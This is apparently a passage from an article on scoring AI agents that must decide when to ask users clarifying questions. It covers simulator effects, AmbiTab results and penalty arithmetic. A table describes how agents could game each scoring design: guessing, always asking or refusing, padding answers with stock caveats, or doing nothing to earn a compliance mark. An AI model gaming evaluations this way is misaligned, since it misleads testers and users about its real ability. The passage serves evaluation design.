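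The choice of simulator can therefore change an agent's score. On the dataset used in the wrong-request test, an agent succeeded 57.7 percent of the time when Qwen simulated the user and 69.3 percent when Gemma did. Ghoroghchian and colleagues don't attribute the whole difference to leakage, because the two simulators also phrase their answers differently and prompt different follow-up questions.

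They also separate asking from solving by having one model ask the questions and another, the same throughout, write the query. They compare the second model's success when nobody asks anything, when the agent asks, and when a script asks about every ambiguity. On AmbiTab-Bird, the rates were 26.3, 66.7 and 86.2 percent, so the agent's questions achieved about two-thirds of the possible gain. On another dataset, the rate stayed between about 8 and 10 percent whatever the agent asked, because the queries were too hard for the model that wrote them. A tester who looked only at final success there would wrongly blame the questions.

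### What each design rewards

Every scoring design has a cheap strategy that earns marks without good judgement.

| Design | What it rewards | How an agent could game it | A partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result only | The right final state | Guess when there are few options | Use tasks where guesses rarely work |
| Paired tasks | Different responses to two similar requests | Learn to spot the edited request | Vary how the requests are edited |
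| Charge per question | Few, useful questions | Pack several questions into one | Charge for the user's effort |
| Separate marks for completion and compliance | Finished work that breaks no rules | Do nothing and collect the compliance mark | Require both for a pass |
| Partial credit for disclosed assumptions | Telling the user about a choice | Add a long list of stock caveats | Let the user reply, then score the result |

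*AgentAbstain* uses paired tasks, which give no credit to an agent that always acts or always refuses. A tester could similarly pair a request that leaves a harmless choice open with one that lacks a consequential detail. But if the tester accepts either acting or asking on the first request, an agent that always asks will pass both, so the scoring also needs a penalty for questions.

If the tester deducts points for each question, they don't have to label any choice as harmless. Suppose that in the ten-request example, an acceptable outcome earns one point, every answer is accurate, and each question loses *c* points. The agent that always acts gets 7 points, the one that always asks gets 10 − 10*c*, and the selective one gets 10 − 3*c*. The agent that always asks scores lower than the selective one because of its needless questions. If *c* is above 0.3, always acting beats always asking.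 If each unwanted outcome also loses *L* points, that threshold rises to 0.3(1 + *L*). The tester still has to choose *c* and *L*, but can publish them and check whether changing them changes the ranking.

The score also depends on how the tester counts questions. The gain per question in *LHAW* favours an agent that asks one very useful question and ignores the other gaps. Subtracting a penalty for each question avoids this. The reward that Elfeki and colleagues used to train a model does something similar. It gives 0.3 points for a question that finds a blocker, −0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, and adds the share of blockers found. In a task with four blockers, each one found is worth 0.55 points, enough to outweigh five wasted questions. That is a sensible way to encourage a model that rarely asks, but it would be a poor measure of how annoying the agent is.

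Results from AmbiTab show that penalizing questions could reverse a real ranking. When prompted to ask directly about anything unclear, the agent had an average success of 49.5 percent, and 66 percent of its questions uncovered a new ambiguity. When prompted to work through a checklist, its success rose to 52.2 percent, but only 29 percent of its questions uncovered a new ambiguity. A tester who doesn't penalize questions would choose the checklist, while a busy user might prefer the direct prompt.

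A tester who uses separate marks, as in *AM-Bench*, shouldn't average them, because an agent that does nothing would then get half marks.

Agents deserve credit for disclosing assumptions, but a fixed half mark is too easy to earn. Some tests instead mark down reasonable caveats, which *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists as a fault in scoring guides, along with requiring one method when several would do. The simulator in *MultiVerse* suggests a better approach. Its simulated user may correct a wrong value the agent states if the agent hasn't yet acted or can still change the result. The tester can then score the final outcome and subtract any harm done before the correction. An agent that mentions its assumption only after buying non-refundable tickets would get little credit for disclosing it.
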